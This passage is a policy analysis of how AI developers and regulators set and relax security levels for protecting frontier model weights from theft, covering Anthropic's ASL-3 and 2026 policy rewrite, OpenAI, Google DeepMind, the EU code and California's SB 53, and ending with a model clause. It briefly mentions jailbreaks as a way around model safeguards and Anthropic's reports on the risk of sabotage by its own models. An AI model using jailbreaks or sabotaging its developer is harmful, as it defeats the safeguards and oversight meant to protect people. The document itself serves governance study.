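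Anthropic applied ASL-3 while it continued testing because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although the evidence did not prove that it had. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up.

#### Which attackers it covered

ASL-3 was meant to protect the weights against activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state campaigns that attack many targets with known methods. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it reasoned that the model should not meaningfully increase the harm they could do.

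This is a sensible way to choose a level, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps undergraduates. But the reasoning leaves out the possibility that a terrorist group gets the weights from a state that stole them.

On 14 May 2025, about a week before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the protection against insiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, as well as anyone working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks than through theft. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic added that few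 employees would be able to steal the weights.

The argument is reasonable for that particular danger. But Anthropic lowered the standard just before having to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the original one.

#### The right to step back down

Anthropic said that it might "remove or adjust" the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but it set no deadline for deciding. The policy required Anthropic to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but that review covered whether they were still suitable and working, and did not require anyone to finish the tests on Opus 4.

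There is no public sign that Anthropic ever used this right. Anthropic's (2026) online log of policy updates mentions no return to ASL-2 up to 26 May 2026, but this is weak evidence because the log does not list the activation either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, is more informative because it commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons.

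Lowering the older model's security may have stopped being worthwhile once newer models needed ASL-3, because Anthropic had to run the controls anyway and exempting one model would have saved little. The case shows that a company will raise security without proof of danger, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a company will lower it when the danger proves absent.

### The 2026 rewrite

The first version of the policy, from 2023, was based on conditional promises. As Anthropic later explained, if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

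Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on 24 February. The company's main reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast development went, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

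The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For weight security, the two differ considerably:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
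| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of internal AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states. That requirement is now a recommendation, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

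Anthropic's remaining firm promises depend on its competitors. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals at that level can make such a case, it will match them or delay until it can. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak security, which may well be the most common situation, since the leading companies are probably only months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

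The rewrite also added some checks. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains how much risk its models pose and why the benefits justify it. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must both approve it. Outsiders can therefore see more of Anthropic's reasoning than before, but they have fewer fixed requirements to hold the company to.

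### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also raised its classifications without proof of danger. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" risk in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It used similar reasoning for its "High" rating for hacking in February 2026 and its August warning about Astra.

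The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* linked dangerous abilities to RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate a team of AI researchers. Using RAND's scale instead of a company's own levels makes the framework easier to compare with others. But Google DeepMind presented some of these measures as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society much less good if other developers did not adopt them. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

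### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can meet them by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the protection of weights. The chapter assumes that only about 5–15 companies will have these duties.

A company that signs the code must name the attackers it intends to stop, given what its models can do now and what it expects them to be able to do soon. The code lists security measures, some of which resemble those on RAND's scale. The company must keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, check the backgrounds of people who could reach them, and review who has access at least every six months. It can substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose, and can phase the measures in as its models become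 more capable.

The burden of proof is on the developer. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail. The developer must also tell the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. If someone copies weights out of the developer's control, the developer generally has five days from learning of its model's involvement to report the breach.

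The code also has an unusually clear rule for when developers can lower security. The weight-security duties do not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. They also end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This fits the earlier estimate that a theft adds little harm once anyone can download an equally capable model.

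The exemption's wording could still cause trouble because it does not specify how to compare two models with different strengths. A model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but much better at designing viruses. A developer should therefore compare each dangerous ability separately.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar in many respects.

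| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | ASL-2 | No single level for all models | Listed measures, phased in | Set by the developer |
| Who must prove what | Staff must show that a model is below the threshold | The company must explain why benefits justify the risk | The developer must justify the risk as acceptable | The developer must publish its approach and follow it |
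| What raises security | Failure to rule out a threshold | A model reaching a listed ability | Unacceptable risk, now or foreseeably soon | Set by the developer |
| What lowers it | A finding that the model is below the threshold | No specific test | A better open model, publication or deletion | Set by the developer |
| Regular review | Yearly for ASL-3 safeguards | Every three to six months | Yearly for the framework, usually six-monthly for top models | Yearly |

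The EU code and the Californian law make it easier to compare companies, but neither sets one security level for all models of a given ability. Two companies with equally dangerous models could prepare for different attackers and both comply, though one covered by the EU code would have to justify its choice to a regulator.

### How competition weakens a default

A developer that adopts strong security alone pays the full cost, but a thief may be able to steal a similar model from someone else. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a thief needs only one of them. Two of the companies have the same yearly chance of theft, and the third is deciding whether to cut its own from 20% to 5%. If the thefts are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one model is:

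| Chance of theft at each rival | Third company at 20% | Third company at 5% | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.8% | 96.2% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 27.8% | 14.3% | 13.5 |

The same improvement achieves over 20 times as much when rivals are well protected as when they are very badly protected. If thieves move on to the easiest target, acting alone helps even less.

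Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little extra risk. It promised that if it lowered its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar provision.

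Each company's reasoning can be correct, and the result can still be bad for everyone. If all three companies use the others' weak security to justify their own, all three stay weak and the chance of theft stays high. Conditional promises help only if companies can check one another's security, and there is little public evidence of how secure even the leading companies are.

Common rules could set a shared minimum, so that no company gains an advantage over its rivals by spending less on security, and outside inspection could let each company check whether the others had complied. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, and that countries align their standards. It also suggests that companies under such a system would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, which could make some protections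 unnecessary. The rules would still not bind thieves or developers in countries that did not join.

### Signs that a default is failing

A company may redefine a threshold as its models approach it. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its old thresholds. By July, the nearest equivalent required either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

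Anthropic also clarified the acceleration test twice, each time choosing the reading that made it harder to meet. In April it specified that AI progress itself had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it added that the test would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady when other causes would have slowed it.

Anthropic may have changed the definition for innocent reasons. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement and has proved difficult to define. It also began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models instead of relying only on the disputed judgement. To help outsiders tell whether a new definition clarifies a commitment or weakens it, a company could apply the old and new definitions to the same model and publish both results.

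Deadlines can loosen in the same way. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days past its three-month limit, and its next policy extended the limit to six months. Anthropic argued that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but the change also made the limit easier to meet.

Exceptions are harder for outsiders to see. Some are unavoidable in a new system, such as those Anthropic still had when it activated ASL-3, but a growing number of open exceptions is a warning sign. A company that grants 20 a quarter and closes 15 will have 40 more open after two years, and an attacker needs only one that leads to the weights. Managers should therefore track how many exceptions are open and how old they are, as well as how many they approved.

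The opposite failure is never lowering the security level. If only 19% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example, the chance that five in a row are all correct is about 1 in 4,000. A company that has raised security five times and never lowered it is therefore probably keeping some restrictions it doesn't need, unless newer models now require them. Other signs are tests that nobody finishes and restrictions that nobody is assigned to review, and government secrecy lasted for similar reasons.

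### A model clause

The threshold for lowering security should be below the threshold for raising it. If a company used a 10% estimated chance of danger for both, small changes in test results could make it switch back and forth. It could instead raise security at 10% and lower it only below 5%. The lower threshold also allows for the possibility that a thief improves the model after stealing it.

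A missed deadline should force a decision without automatically removing protection. If the security measures lapsed on a fixed date, a delay in testing would expose the weights, but if they continued by default, nobody would have a reason to finish the tests. Sending overdue cases to the board avoids both problems, provided the board has to give written reasons for keeping measures that slow research.

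The person who decides should not also be responsible for releasing products. The EU code suggests a similar separation between the executives who monitor risk and those who run the business. The levels, percentages and dates below are examples, which a developer should replace with its own estimates.

> We will protect every new model at SL3 from its first saved copy, including internal versions, unless a freely downloadable model is at least as capable in every dangerous ability we test. Anyone who wants a lower level must show that the attackers it would let in could do little extra harm with the model. The chief risk officer, who manages no products, will decide, and the level will stay if the tests are inconclusive. We will begin an upgrade to a higher level when we expect to need it within 12 months. If we put the chance that a model needs the higher level above 10% before the upgrade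 is ready, we will keep that model offline. We will lower a model's level within 14 days once that chance falls below 5%, or once a free model matches ours in every dangerous ability, though we may keep measures that cost little and do not slow research. We will review each model every three months. If tests are overdue, the board will decide within 30 days and give written reasons for any restriction it keeps. Every exception will have an owner and an end date. A new definition of a threshold will apply only to models whose training starts after we publish it.
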